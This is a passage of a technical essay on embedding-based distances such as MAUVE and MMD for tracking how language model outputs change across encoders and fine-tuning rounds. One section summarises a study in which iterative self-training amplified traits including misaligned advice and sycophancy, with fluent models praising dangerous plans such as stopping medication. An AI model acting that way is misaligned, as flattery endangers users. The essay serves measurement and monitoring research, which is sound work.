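| GPT-2 and a subsequence kernel | Web text | 0.783 |
| GPT-2 and an n-gram kernel | Web text | 0.727 |

RoBERTa was trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 uses only the text to the left. GloVe is older and much simpler. Like the encoder in the pill example, it gives each word one vector whatever the context. Yet GloVe's scores agreed almost perfectly with GPT-2's, and they matched human judgements of which texts were more human-like slightly better than GPT-2's did (a worst-case correlation of 0.928 compared with 0.857).

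GloVe did well because the models being compared differed in their choice of words. When Pillutla and colleagues shuffled all the words in each text, GloVe's scores could not change, while GPT-2's did. The high correlation therefore doesn't show how GloVe would rank two models that use the same words in a different order.

The string kernels' weaker agreement is harder to interpret. Pillutla and colleagues used only 800 texts for the n-gram kernel and 200 for the subsequence kernel, instead of the usual 5,000, to keep the computing time under two hours. They also estimated the score from nearest neighbours rather than clusters. The gaps between models were often smaller than the variation between repeated runs. But they reported the kernel settings that agreed best with human judgement, which should have helped the kernels.

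Another experiment tested whether an encoder favours text from its own language model. GPT-2 and Grover each wrote news articles, and each also served as the encoder. Under both encoders, Grover's articles were closer to real news than GPT-2's, at every model size and sampling setting. This rules out a bias large enough to reverse the comparison. But Grover was built for news, so it probably had a clear lead that a small bias could not reverse. Anyone comparing two models with similar abilities would be safer with an encoder unrelated to either.

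Even in these experiments, some of the finer results depended on the encoder. With Grover's embeddings, news from the second-largest GPT-2 ranked higher than news from the largest. The best nucleus threshold for GPT-2 was 0.92 with Grover's embeddings, while all thresholds from 0.9 to 1 scored roughly the same with GPT-2's own embeddings. The best threshold for the second-largest model also differed between RoBERTa's and GPT-2's embeddings.

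The choice of encoder can also bias results against a whole family of models. In image generation, Stein and colleagues (2023) found that diffusion models scored much worse than an older type of generator under the standard encoder, Inception, although people judged the diffusion models' images to be as good or better. Pillutla and colleagues compared the two types using a different encoder. The diffusion model they tested still scored much worse, but its faces had visible flaws, such as mismatched eyes, which were consistent with that score.

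### Four distances and five encoders

Franca and Tong's experiment separates the effect of the encoder from that of the distance. They collected 1,024 texts from each of 16 generators trained or built on the same web corpus. Eleven were diffusion or flow models, one was an ordinary left-to-right model, and four were simple programs designed to exploit a popular score based on how well GPT-2 predicts a text. One program cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, and another fills the first half of the text with random common tokens and copies it into the second half.

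One study embedded texts with GPT-2 Large, BERT, RoBERTa and two contrastively trained encoders, MPNet and E5. For each encoder, it ranked the generators by four distances from human text: MAUVE, the Fréchet distance, the energy distance and MMD². With the encoder fixed, the four distances gave nearly the same ranking, with rank correlations from 0.922 to 0.997 and a mean of 0.970. Changing the encoder changed the ranks of several of the trained generators, and ELF-M, a flow model, went from second place to ninth.

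The agreement between distances is less impressive than it looks, because the four programs produce obvious nonsense. If every distance ranks them in the last four places in the same order, a correlation of 0.922 across all 16 generators corresponds to only 0.81 across the 12 trained ones, and 0.970 to 0.93. In a related comparison, leaving out the four programs raised the correlation between the predictability score and a language model's judgements from 0.46 to 0.90. All four distances also used the same preprocessed vectors, which may have made their results more alike. Still, the choice of distance seems to matter less than the choice of encoder, as Liu and colleagues also found when they tested every combination of four embeddings and four distances.

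The changes in rank between encoders could partly be noise. Franca and Tong drew one set of texts per generator, so they couldn't measure how much the ranks would change with new texts and the same encoder. They found that ranks also depend on the number of texts. With GPT-2's features, raising the number from 128 to 1,024 moved the model Duo from fourth place to eighth.

Noise seems less likely to explain ELF-M's fall. In the main comparison, which uses GPT-2's features with different preprocessing, seven trained models have MAUVE scores between 0.780 and 0.925, including ELF-M at 0.862. The next model scores 0.609. To finish ninth, ELF-M would have to fall behind at least two of the models that scored 0.609 or lower.

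Another of their measurements suggests a possible reason. They fitted one compression program to human text and another to a model's text, then counted the extra bits each needed to encode the other's texts. The program fitted to human text needed 0.050 extra bits per byte for ELF-M's writing, while the program fitted to ELF-M's writing needed 0.181 extra for human text. ELF-M's texts therefore look realistic, at least over a few characters at a time, but lack some of the variety of human writing. An encoder that is more sensitive to fluency than to subject matter could rank ELF-M high, and one that is more sensitive to subject matter could rank it low. People who read 35-word openings rated ELF-M highest of all 12 trained models, but they couldn't notice missing variety from single excerpts.

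### Why wide agreement can hide narrow disagreement

Pillutla and colleagues' results are compatible with Franca and Tong's because the correlation between encoders, like MAUVE's correlation with human judgement, depends on how much the models differ. In Pillutla and colleagues' web text experiments, MAUVE ranged from 0.019 for a small model that always picks the most probable token to 0.955 for the largest model with nucleus sampling, and any reasonable encoder can rank those two correctly.

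A simple calculation shows how much the spread matters. Suppose each encoder's score for a model is the model's true score plus an error peculiar to that encoder, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation between two encoders' scores is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.05²) = 0.97.

If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.03, the correlation falls to 0.26, even though the encoders are just as accurate as before. Successive rounds of one model are more like this second case, so a correlation of 0.97 across the GPT-2 family is little reason to trust an encoder's ordering of rounds 3 and 4.

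*CREDENCE* (2026), which evaluates ways of splitting a claim into simpler ones, found the same pattern with a sentence-similarity score. Replacing its encoder with either of two smaller ones gave correlations of at least 0.92. Each replacement reversed the order of only one pair of models, whose average scores differed by less than 0.3 percentage points. The correlations were weaker (0.87 to 0.89) on the dataset with more varied paraphrases, where the encoders had to detect whether different words meant the same thing.

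Encoders also differ in the kinds of change they detect. Liu and colleagues tested MAUVE on deliberately damaged passages with two encoders, GPT-2 and ELECTRA. ELECTRA is trained to spot words that another network has substituted. Higher scores in this test mean a larger distance from human text, relative to chance variation.

| Change to the passages | GPT-2 | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 27.3 | 2.5 |
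| Contradictions | 27.6 | 2.6 |
| Sentences in a different order | 24.5 | 13.7 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 1.1 | 72.5 |
| Sentences from other documents | 44.9 | 76.2 |

With GPT-2 embeddings, a harmless paraphrase produces a much larger distance than scrambling the words of every sentence, but with ELECTRA embeddings it produces a much smaller one. Neither encoder separates contradictions from paraphrases. If one round of fine-tuning mainly changed a model's phrasing and the next damaged its grammar, the first round would probably produce the larger distance with GPT-2 and the second with ELECTRA.

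### Text beyond the limit

Some differences between encoders arise because each has a maximum input length, and most software silently drops any text beyond it. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) lists the default limits of five encoders that earlier studies used to evaluate synthetic text: 75 tokens for one, 128 for another and 256 for the other three. The paper's own texts were scientific abstracts of about 300 tokens and clinical notes of about 450, so the encoder with the shortest limit would process roughly the first quarter of an abstract and the first sixth of a note.

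Truncation is an especially clear case of the data-processing inequality, because the encoder receives only the opening of each answer. Suppose a model's answers are always 300 tokens long, and fine-tuning removes a safety warning from the last paragraph. If the encoder truncates its input at 256 tokens, the distribution of openings may be the same before and after fine-tuning, and every distance between the two embedding distributions would then be zero.

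It helps to count how many answers exceed the embedding model's input limit before embedding them. Splitting long answers into passages and embedding each one keeps all the text, but the passages from one answer are not independent, so a permutation test has to keep them together.

### Weak encoders and flattering scores

Hu and colleagues also computed MAUVE for one synthetic dataset with several encoders. Two small ones, stsb-roberta-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, gave higher scores than the much larger and newer Qwen3-Embedding-4B. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making privacy-preserving synthetic data, likewise warns that stronger embeddings widen the measured gap between real and synthetic text. We would expect this from the inequality, because an encoder that cannot distinguish two kinds of text makes them look alike, which raises MAUVE.

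The two small encoders also have default limits of 75 and 256 tokens, so their higher scores may come partly from truncation. A fairer test of encoder strength would give every encoder the same first 75 tokens.

An encoder's strength also depends on the task. If an encoder is excellent at retrieving documents on the same topic, its embeddings may reflect little of an answer's tone, and a larger encoder's embeddings may reflect even less. For their main results, Hu and colleagues chose encoders trained on scientific and medical writing, with limits of 512 tokens. These suit abstracts and clinical notes, but a study of flattery would need a different encoder.

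### Crowded vectors and incompatible scales

Many encoders place all texts in a narrow cone, a property called *anisotropy*. This can happen when every embedding contains the same large component. For example, if two texts have embeddings (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), their cosine similarity is 4/5, so their cosine distance is 0.2. The shared 2 in the first coordinate carries no information about either text, but without it the vectors would be at right angles and the distance would be 1.

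Gao and colleagues measured the average cosine distance between pairs of sentences in two collections, scientific papers and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The average settled at around 0.2 for the encoder e5-large, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.8 for all-mpnet. The three perform about equally well in practical use, so an encoder that places sentences close together isn't necessarily worse.

Neither raw distances nor noise floors are comparable across these encoders. For normalised embeddings, the average cosine distance between two texts equals the total variance. The earlier formula for the centroid shift between identical models then gives the following values for 500 independent texts from each model.

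| Encoder | Average distance between texts | Typical shift between identical models |
|---|---|---|
| e5-large | 0.2 | 0.028 |
| bge-large | 0.6 | 0.049 |
| all-mpnet | 0.8 | 0.057 |

A shift of 0.05 is nearly twice the typical chance shift with e5-large, but chance shifts of that size are ordinary with the other two encoders. Someone who measured round 1 with all-mpnet and round 2 with e5-large could get a smaller shift in round 2 even if the model had changed more.

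Pooling can also make the scale of distances vary between texts under one encoder. If an encoder averaged sentence vectors, embeddings of answers made of five unrelated sentences would have a fifth of the variance of single-sentence embeddings, so they would lie closer together. Gao and colleagues found that variety within a text predicts this crowding better than length does. Fine-tuning that makes answers cover more subjects could therefore shrink distances that come from differences unrelated to the number of subjects.

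Published MAUVE scores have similar problems. *ELF* (2026) reports 0.831 for ELF-B, which is smaller than ELF-M, using the ModernBERT-large encoder and about 5,120 texts. Franca and Tong report 0.862 for ELF-M, using GPT-2 Large and 1,024 texts. Liu and colleagues obtained 0.09 for ELF-L, the largest of the three, using GPT-2 Large and 500 texts. The highest and lowest scores both come from GPT-2 Large, so model size, sampling settings or text length must account for some of the gap. These scores don't show which version writes most like a person.

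### Freezing the encoder

The simplest precaution is to use one encoder for every comparison and never update it. The tokeniser, the pooling method, the maximum length, any prompt placed around the text, and whether to normalise must also stay fixed. A company that offers embeddings as an online service may replace the model behind it, so an encoder with downloadable weights is safer for a long project.

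Storing the texts themselves is also important. Embeddings from two encoders usually can't be compared, so anyone who switches encoders will need the texts to embed them all again with the new one.

Freezing the encoder keeps the measurements consistent across rounds, but it also preserves the encoder's limitations. For example, if the encoder processes only the first 256 tokens, the measured distance will not reflect changes at the end of longer answers in any round.

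### Putting encoders on a common scale

Dividing each distance by a reference distance from the same encoder removes the crudest differences in scale. *Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility* (2026) compares two embedding spaces by dividing distances in each by the median distance from a real embedding to its nearest neighbour, which was 13.5 in one space and 12.4 in the other. A value of 1 then equals that median. This works as long as both spaces contain the same texts, because adding texts brings nearest neighbours closer.

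Liu and colleagues instead score damaged passages relative to the noise floor. If two sets of human texts have an average distance of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, a distance of 0.030 gets a score of 10 because it is 10 standard deviations above that average.

Such a score measures how detectable a change is, not how large it is. Liu and colleagues ran CHORD with several language models as encoders, keeping the passages, prompt and distance the same, so the scores differ only because of the encoder. Contradictions scored 84.3 with Qwen3.5-27B, 26.9 with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen and 14.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. Scores also depend on the sample size. For MMD², chance variation is roughly inversely proportional to the number of texts, so ten times as many texts would turn a score of 14 into about 140.

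The distance produced by a known edit, such as those suggested earlier for calibrating a single encoder, may be a better unit for comparing results across encoders. Suppose new answers differ from the old ones by 0.030 under one encoder and 0.006 under another, while reformatting the old answers as bullet points moves them by 0.100 and 0.020. The first encoder's distances are five times as large, but under both encoders the change is 30% of the effect of reformatting.

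### Whitening

*Whitening* subtracts the average embedding, rotates the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes any large component that all texts share, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps directions with a lot of ordinary variation from dominating.

For example, suppose ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 along a direction that reflects topic and 0.05 along one that reflects politeness. If fine-tuning moves the average by 0.05 along both, the raw shifts are equal. After whitening, they are 0.1 and 1 standard deviations, so the change in topic is small compared with the usual variation and the change in politeness is large.

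The averages and standard deviations should come from a fixed set of reference texts, as they do in Franca and Tong's experiment. If they were calculated from the two samples being compared, a larger shift would also raise the standard deviation it is divided by. For example, a politeness shift of 0.5 would give a whitened shift of 10 with the reference standard deviation of 0.05. Pooling the old and new answers would raise the standard deviation to 0.255 and reduce the whitened shift to 1.96. The pooled value could never exceed 2, however far the model moved.

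Whitening also amplifies noise, because it gives every direction a variance of 1, including directions in which texts barely differ. With 500 independent texts on each side, two identical models would typically have a whitened centroid shift of 0.09 in two dimensions and 0.72 in 128. The politeness shift of 1 in the example is therefore obvious in two dimensions but much less clear in 128.

Franca and Tong limited this problem by keeping only the 128 directions with the most variation in the reference text. However, a new habit that rarely occurs in the reference text may lie in a direction they dropped. Whitening also cannot restore information that the encoder did not capture. Its benefits are uncertain even in retrieval, where researchers have tested it most. Gao and colleagues cite studies in which whitening and similar corrections did not significantly improve retrieval results.

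### Using several encoders

A second encoder helps only if it can detect things the first can't. Two contrastive encoders trained on similar paraphrases probably miss most of the same things, so their agreement adds little. A more useful set might combine a semantic encoder that accepts long texts, pooled hidden states from a language model, a style encoder, and a string kernel, which uses no encoder. Franca and Tong recommend a similar mixture, including their compression measure, which doesn't depend on a neural network. But that measure is severely limited, because it uses at most two and a half bytes of context, or about two letters.

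By the data-processing inequality, an encoder cannot create a difference between identical output distributions. So if one encoder shows a difference clearly above its own noise floor, after correction for the number of encoders, the models differ, even if the other encoders show no difference. The difference may still be harmless, as GPT-2's high score for paraphrases shows.

Averaging scores across encoders would discard the most useful information. Text with shuffled words scored 1.1 with GPT-2 and 72.5 with ELECTRA. The average, 36.8, suggests a moderate change, although neither score was moderate. Listed separately, the scores suggest a change that strongly affects ELECTRA's embeddings but barely affects GPT-2's last-token embedding, such as damage to word order.

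The same applies to Liu and Han's retraining experiment, where the eight models grew much more alike under only one of two encoders. An average would have shown only that they had become somewhat more alike. With separate results, someone can read the texts to find out what the models now have in common that only one encoder detects. With MMD, the witness function under that encoder can help choose which answers to read first.

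## Following the distance over training rounds

Developers may fine-tune a model repeatedly, sometimes on data that includes its own earlier answers. They can measure a distance after each round to check whether the changes are adding up, cancelling out or stopping. The result can depend on whether they measure from round 0, the previous round or human text.

### Three series

Distance from the previous round and distance from round 0 can each miss movement that the other shows. Suppose each of ten rounds moves a model's centroid by 0.03 in the same direction. With 500 texts on each side, two samples from the same model are typically 0.049 apart, so comparing neighbouring rounds would probably not detect any of the ten shifts, even though round 10 is 0.30 from round 0. Now suppose the centroid moves 0.30 to the right in every odd round and back in every even one. The distance from the previous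 round is always 0.30, but the distance from round 0 is zero after every even round.

A model's distance from human text can stay the same even when fine-tuning moves the model's centroid. For example, if the human centroid is at (0, 0) and the model's centroid moves from (0.4, 0) to (0, 0.4), it has moved by 0.57, but its distance from the human centroid is still 0.4.

If a distance obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), the distance from round 0 to a later round is at most the sum of the steps between them. Centroid shift, MMD, the Wasserstein distance and the Fréchet distance all obey it, but their squares don't, so published values of MMD² or F² need to be square-rooted before they are added up.

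### How steps combine

Let cₜ be the centroid's displacement from its round 0 position after t rounds, and suppose round t moves the centroid by a vector eₜ of length 0.02. If all these vectors point in the same direction, the distance from round 0, ‖cₜ‖, is 0.02t.

If the pushes have independent random directions, then cₜ = e₁ + … + eₜ. The squared length of cₜ is the sum of the squared lengths of the t pushes, plus cross terms that average zero. The mean squared distance is therefore 0.0004t, and the typical distance is 0.02√t.

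In the third pattern, something pulls the model back towards its starting point. Mixing some of the original training data into every round could have this effect. If each round keeps 80% of the existing displacement and adds a new random push, then

cₜ = 0.8cₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

and the mean squared distance v follows vₜ = 0.64vₜ₋₁ + 0.0004. It stops growing when v = 0.0004/0.36 = 0.0011, which is a distance of 0.033.

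| Round | Same direction | Independent | Pulled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.063 | 0.033 |
| 25 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.033 |

The pulled-back model's centroid still moves about 0.021 in every round, slightly more than the push alone would move it, because the pull moves it too.

*Anchored or Drifting* (2026) describes a similar pattern in images and texts that a model repeatedly regenerates. The distance from the original sample rises and then levels off, and the paper summarises each path by how quickly the distance levels off and at what value.

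### Few rounds and noisy distances

Sampling noise makes these patterns much harder to tell apart in real measurements. With 500 independent texts from each round and a total variance of 0.6, it adds about 0.0024 to every squared distance. After five rounds, the typical measured distances would be 0.111 for pushes in the same direction, 0.066 for independent pushes and 0.058 for the pulled-back model. A model that hasn't changed would typically measure 0.049, so only the pushes in the same direction stand out clearly. After 25 rounds, the three distances would be 0.502, 0.111 and 0.059.

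A single series of rounds can also differ from the typical one. In a high-dimensional space, independent directions are nearly at right angles, so the distance stays close to 0.02√t. But if fine-tuning can only move a model up or down one axis, five independent moves will all go the same way one time in 16, and the result would look exactly like steady drift.

Noise biases any check of whether successive steps point in the same direction, so the check is a less reliable way to distinguish the patterns than it seems. The sample from round 3 ends one measured step and starts the next. If its centroid happens to lie too far to the right, the step into round 3 goes too far right and the step out of it goes too far left, so the model appears to reverse.

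In the example, this error subtracts 0.0012 on average from the inner product of two successive steps, and each measured step has a squared length of about 0.0028. Independent pushes would therefore give a measured cosine of about −0.43 instead of 0. Even a model moving in a straight line would give (0.0004 − 0.0012)/0.0028 = −0.29. The true cosine for the pulled-back model, once its distance has levelled off, is only −0.1. Drawing two independent samples from each round solves this problem, with one used for the step into that round and the other for the step out of it.

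Adding up the distances measured from one round to the next has a similar problem. A model that never changes would appear to move 0.049 each round, or about 1.2 over 25 rounds.

### Scores with a ceiling

A distance that levels off may mean that the model has stopped moving away, but it may also mean that the score has run out of room. A centroid of unit vectors has length at most 1, so two such centroids can be at most 2 apart. For a Gaussian kernel, every similarity lies between 0 and 1, so

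MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y) ≤ 1 + 1 − 0 = 2,

and MMD cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41. MAUVE stays between 0 and 1. None of these scores can show drift without bound, because a quantity with a ceiling cannot keep rising by a fixed amount per round.

In practice, the maximum distance is often much lower. If the total variance is 0.6, each centroid has length 0.63, and two centroids at right angles are 0.89 apart. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring models that repeatedly improve themselves, halves the cosine distance between a baseline response and a later one to get a score from 0 to 1. Embeddings at right angles score 0.5. With e5-large, whose average cosine distance between sentences was about 0.2, two ordinary sentences would score about 0.1, so the score might never reach 0.5.

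The next table shows how saturation can hide movement. Suppose a model always gives one answer, and its embedding (not normalised here) moves by 1 in the same direction each round.

| Round | True distance | MMD, σ = 1 | MMD, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.31 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.89 |

With σ = 1, the model seems to stop after round 3. The wider kernel shows that it is still moving. Several checks can help to distinguish a true plateau from a saturated score:

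1. *Find the practical ceiling.* Calculate the score between round 0 and texts that are obviously different, such as answers to unrelated questions. A plateau close to this value is suspicious.
2. *Look at the latest steps.* If the model has stopped changing, the distance from the previous round falls to the noise floor.
3. *Start again from a later round.* If round 20 replaces round 0 as the reference and the score climbs back to its ceiling by round 25, the model is still moving away. The distance also rises at first for the pulled-back model, but levels off at 0.047, which is √2 times its plateau from round 0.
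4. *Make a known change.* Edit the latest answers in a way that matters, such as deleting every safety warning. If the score from round 0 hardly moves, its flatness is poor evidence that the model is stable.

It also helps to track something without a ceiling, or with a distant one, such as the average number of words per answer.

### One clustering for every round

MAUVE requires an extra precaution because it usually reruns k-means for each pair of samples. Suppose a model writes about two subjects, and each answer is either polite or blunt. Between rounds 0 and 1, the share of blunt answers rises from 20% to 80% on both subjects. If k-means with two clusters splits the answers by subject, the two rounds have identical histograms and MAUVE is 1.

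In round 2, the model becomes polite again and drops one subject. In round 3, the share of blunt answers again rises from 20% to 80%. This time k-means separates polite answers from blunt ones, because only one subject is left. The histograms for the two rounds are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and MAUVE is about 0.36.

Fitting one clustering on texts from all the rounds avoids this. With four clusters, one for each combination of subject and tone, MAUVE is 0.36 for both pairs. Each round should contribute the same number of texts, so that no round dominates the placement of the clusters. When a new round arrives, one can either refit the clusters and recalculate every earlier score, or keep the old clusters, in which case a new kind of answer will join the nearest one.

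Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show how much change refitting can hide, though they studied a model's internal activations rather than its texts. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a combination of a few learned features, on the original Pythia-160M, a small open model. They then applied it to five generations of the model trained on its own text. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors grew in each generation, relative to a model trained on real text. Adapting the autoencoder to each generation removed most of this gap, so the adapted versions alone would have suggested that little had changed.

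Even with shared clusters, MAUVE scores from successive rounds can't be added up. If the first subject's share in the earlier two-subject example rises from 50% to 80% in six steps of five points, each step lowers MAUVE by only 0.0001 or 0.0002, and the six drops add up to about 0.001. Comparing the first and last rounds directly gives a drop of 0.12. With real samples, noise makes the sum too large, because two samples from the same model score about 0.97 instead of 1.

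### Controls for repeated training

Further training on almost anything changes a model, so a growing distance from round 0 doesn't show what caused the growth. Gupte and colleagues therefore trained a control series of models for the same number of steps and on the same amount of data, but with fresh human-written text in each generation. After five generations, the perplexity of the Pythia model trained on its own text was 2.13 times that of the control. For Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, the ratio was 1.46. An embedding study could use the same kind of control and measure the distance between the two series at each round.

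In *Learning by Surprise* (2024), repeatedly fine-tuning Llama 2 7B lowered the entropy of its text when the training documents were model-written but not when they were human-written, so repeated fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss of variety.

It also helps to repeat the whole series, because runs with the same set-up can shift in different directions. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), models trained repeatedly on their own expressions, each either true or false. Of five runs in one set-up, one shifted quickly to only true expressions, another quickly to only false ones, and a third slowly to true ones. The other two kept equal proportions of true and false expressions for all ten generations. It's better to calculate each run's distance before averaging, because averaging the five centroids first would partly cancel the opposite shifts.

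### Does training on a model's own output amplify its traits?

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a model's tendencies grow when it trains on its own output. An *idempotent* operation, such as rounding to the nearest integer, has no further effect when repeated.

Roe and colleagues studied seven traits: mystical "bliss", misaligned advice, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misanthropy. They first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait. This "seed model" generated training data for the next model, and each later model did the same for its successor. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 prompts from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the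 trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

In supervised training, each cycle started again from the original model and trained it on answers to requests for advice from the previous cycle's model. Traits usually persisted or faded. The "lucky" trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets of 250 or 1,000 answers kept the bliss score steady without raising it.

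Roe and colleagues repeated the configurations that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. When they kept the same seed model, 43 of 170 runs amplified the trait again, 36 of them for hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, only one of 170 did. But a retrained seed model often failed to pick up the trait, which left little to amplify. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 raised the trait from just over 5% to over 40%.

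**Document training.** For bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia, models wrote free-form documents instead of answers. Across four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, 12 of 270 runs (4.4%) amplified the trait: five for bliss, two for misalignment and five for Nvidia. In the main examples, which used Qwen3-32B, a trait grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50.

**Preference training.** *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues tested four traits on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using answers from the latest model as preferred and answers from the original model as rejected. When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, bliss and "lucky" grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. When each cycle restarted from the original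 weights, traits mostly stayed level. The one exception was the combination of a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where growth stopped after the second cycle.

The same model showed no significant amplification when it trained continually on its own documents, so carrying the weights forward doesn't explain this growth by itself. DPO also pushes the model away from its original answers in every cycle, much like the repeated pushes in one direction in the earlier example.

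Amplification usually made the writing worse. In supervised training, one "lucky" model ended up producing almost nothing but emojis. In preference training, coherence scores stayed fairly high, but average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle. Sycophancy may be the more worrying case, since the amplified models remained fluent while praising dangerous plans, such as stopping medication.

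### What an embedding distance would add

Roe and colleagues mainly measure the judge's scores and perplexity, and use emoji counts and sentence length to describe the damage. The judge scores only the traits specified in its prompt. If the bliss score stays at 60 for ten cycles, the answers may be stable, or they may have changed in every other respect. Measuring the distance between each cycle's answers and the previous cycle's could distinguish these cases without anyone guessing in advance what might change. It might also have detected the shortening of sentences, which the coherence score largely failed to reflect.

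The judge's scale also has a ceiling, so a seed model that already scores above 85 cannot rise by 15 points. Its trait therefore can't count as amplified under Roe and colleagues' definition, however extreme its answers become.

But a distance alone can't show whether a trait has grown or faded. Suppose the original model's centroid is at (0, 0) and the seed model's is at (0.20, 0). A run whose centroid moves to (0.05, 0) as the trait fades and one whose centroid moves to (0.35, 0) as it grows both end up 0.15 from the seed model. Projecting onto the line from the original model to the seed model, as in the earlier flattery example, would distinguish them, because the first is 25% of the way along the line and the second is 175%. Movement at right angles to this line could show the loss of coherence. However, 12 prompts are too few to estimate the line well.

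### MAUVE across generations

Few studies seem to have calculated MMD, MAUVE or centroid shift between training generations. One exception is Liu and Han's retraining experiment, which measured centroid shift from round 0. Other studies report MAUVE for particular generations, usually against human text.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a newer model with 360 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They then had each model write continuations, fine-tuned the original pretrained model on that text, and repeated this up to generation 9. The table compares generations 0 and 9 under several sampling rules. Perplexity is measured on human-written test text. The diversity score falls when a text repeats phrases, and human text scores 88.8.

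| Model and sampling | MAUVE | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, always the top token | 0.010 to 0.010 | 29 to 83 | 1.0 to 0.7 |
| GPT-2, temperature 1 | 0.90 to 0.07 | 29 to 59 | 94.9 to 99.8 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.9 | 0.94 to 0.23 | 29 to 45 | 87.8 to 25.1 |
| GPT-2, top 50 tokens | 0.95 to 0.70 | 29 to 48 | 84.6 to 70.2 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 1 | 0.91 to 0.84 | 13 to 15 | 90.8 to 91.6 |

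The MAUVE score in the first row is saturated. GPT-2's text was so repetitive from the start that the score was already close to its minimum, and it stayed there while perplexity nearly tripled. MAUVE fell steeply in both of the next two rows, but one model's text became more random than human writing and the other's became far more repetitive. Distinguishing these changes requires a second measure alongside distance from human text.

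*No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) found the opposite kind of saturation. The experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for six generations, each continuing from the last. In every generation, the model wrote 80 long documents on the same 40 topics, then trained on 40 of those documents. By generation 6, one essay about the kindness of strangers repeated the same two paragraphs in alternation about eight more times, until it reached the length limit.

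Mitchell measured this repetition with an *entropy rate* that requires no language model. For each position i in a document of n words, let Λᵢ be the length of the shortest run of words starting there that hasn't already appeared. The estimate is

H = n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + … + Λₙ),

or log₂ n divided by the average Λ. Repetition makes the runs longer and the entropy rate lower. For 1,500 words, log₂ n is 10.55, so an average run of 3 words gives 3.5 bits per word. By generation 6, documents averaged 0.79 bits per word, which corresponds to runs of about 13 words. The repetitive essay had only 0.08.

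Training on the 40 documents with the highest entropy rates, instead of a random 40, slowed the decline. Documents in generation 6 then averaged 1.43 bits per word and had 42% more distinct three-word sequences. Choosing documents by the model's own uncertainty about each token did not significantly improve any of the three measures of text diversity. The standard deviation of that uncertainty across documents fell from 2.17 to 0.13 after one generation, so there was little difference left to rank documents by. Most of the change in this spread came in the first round, even though the texts kept deteriorating.

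Yet MAUVE at generation 6 was between 0.987 and 0.993 under all three selection rules. Mitchell concludes that the models preserved similarity in embedding space and that the benefit of filtering was lexical. A simpler explanation may be that MAUVE didn't detect the damage because it used only the first 512 tokens, whereas the prompts specified at least 3,000 words and the repetition in the example began after eight sections. With 80 documents per sample, the usual rule would also give only eight clusters. Because the paper doesn't identify the reference texts, the scores might show only that the three sets of models resembled one another. A better test would embed later passages and compare them with generation 0.

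### Rephrasing without retraining

Text can also drift when the model stays the same. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, asked a model to rephrase a sentence, then to rephrase the result, and so on for 50 steps. The model saw only the latest sentence at each step, which makes the process a Markov chain. They used the opening sentences of 450 documents from three collections and measured how similar each rephrasing was to the previous sentence and to the original.

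When the model always chose the most probable token, chains usually settled on one sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". In this cycle, the distance from the previous step stays constant, while the distance from the original alternates between zero and that value.

With random sampling, the chains kept producing new sentences. GPT-4o-mini wrote 24 to 31 distinct sentences on average in 50 steps, depending on the collection, and 104 to 163 in 500 steps. In the last 50 of those 500 steps, 66% to 76% of chains still produced at least one new sentence. An encoder would place most of these rephrasings close together, so the distance from the original could easily have levelled off by then even though many chains were still producing new sentences.

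These chains are a poor guide to what happens over training rounds. Each step in a chain applies the same model and prompt, so by the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between two sets of sentences cannot grow from one step to the next. Retraining changes the model, and two models that start out almost identical can move further apart in every round.
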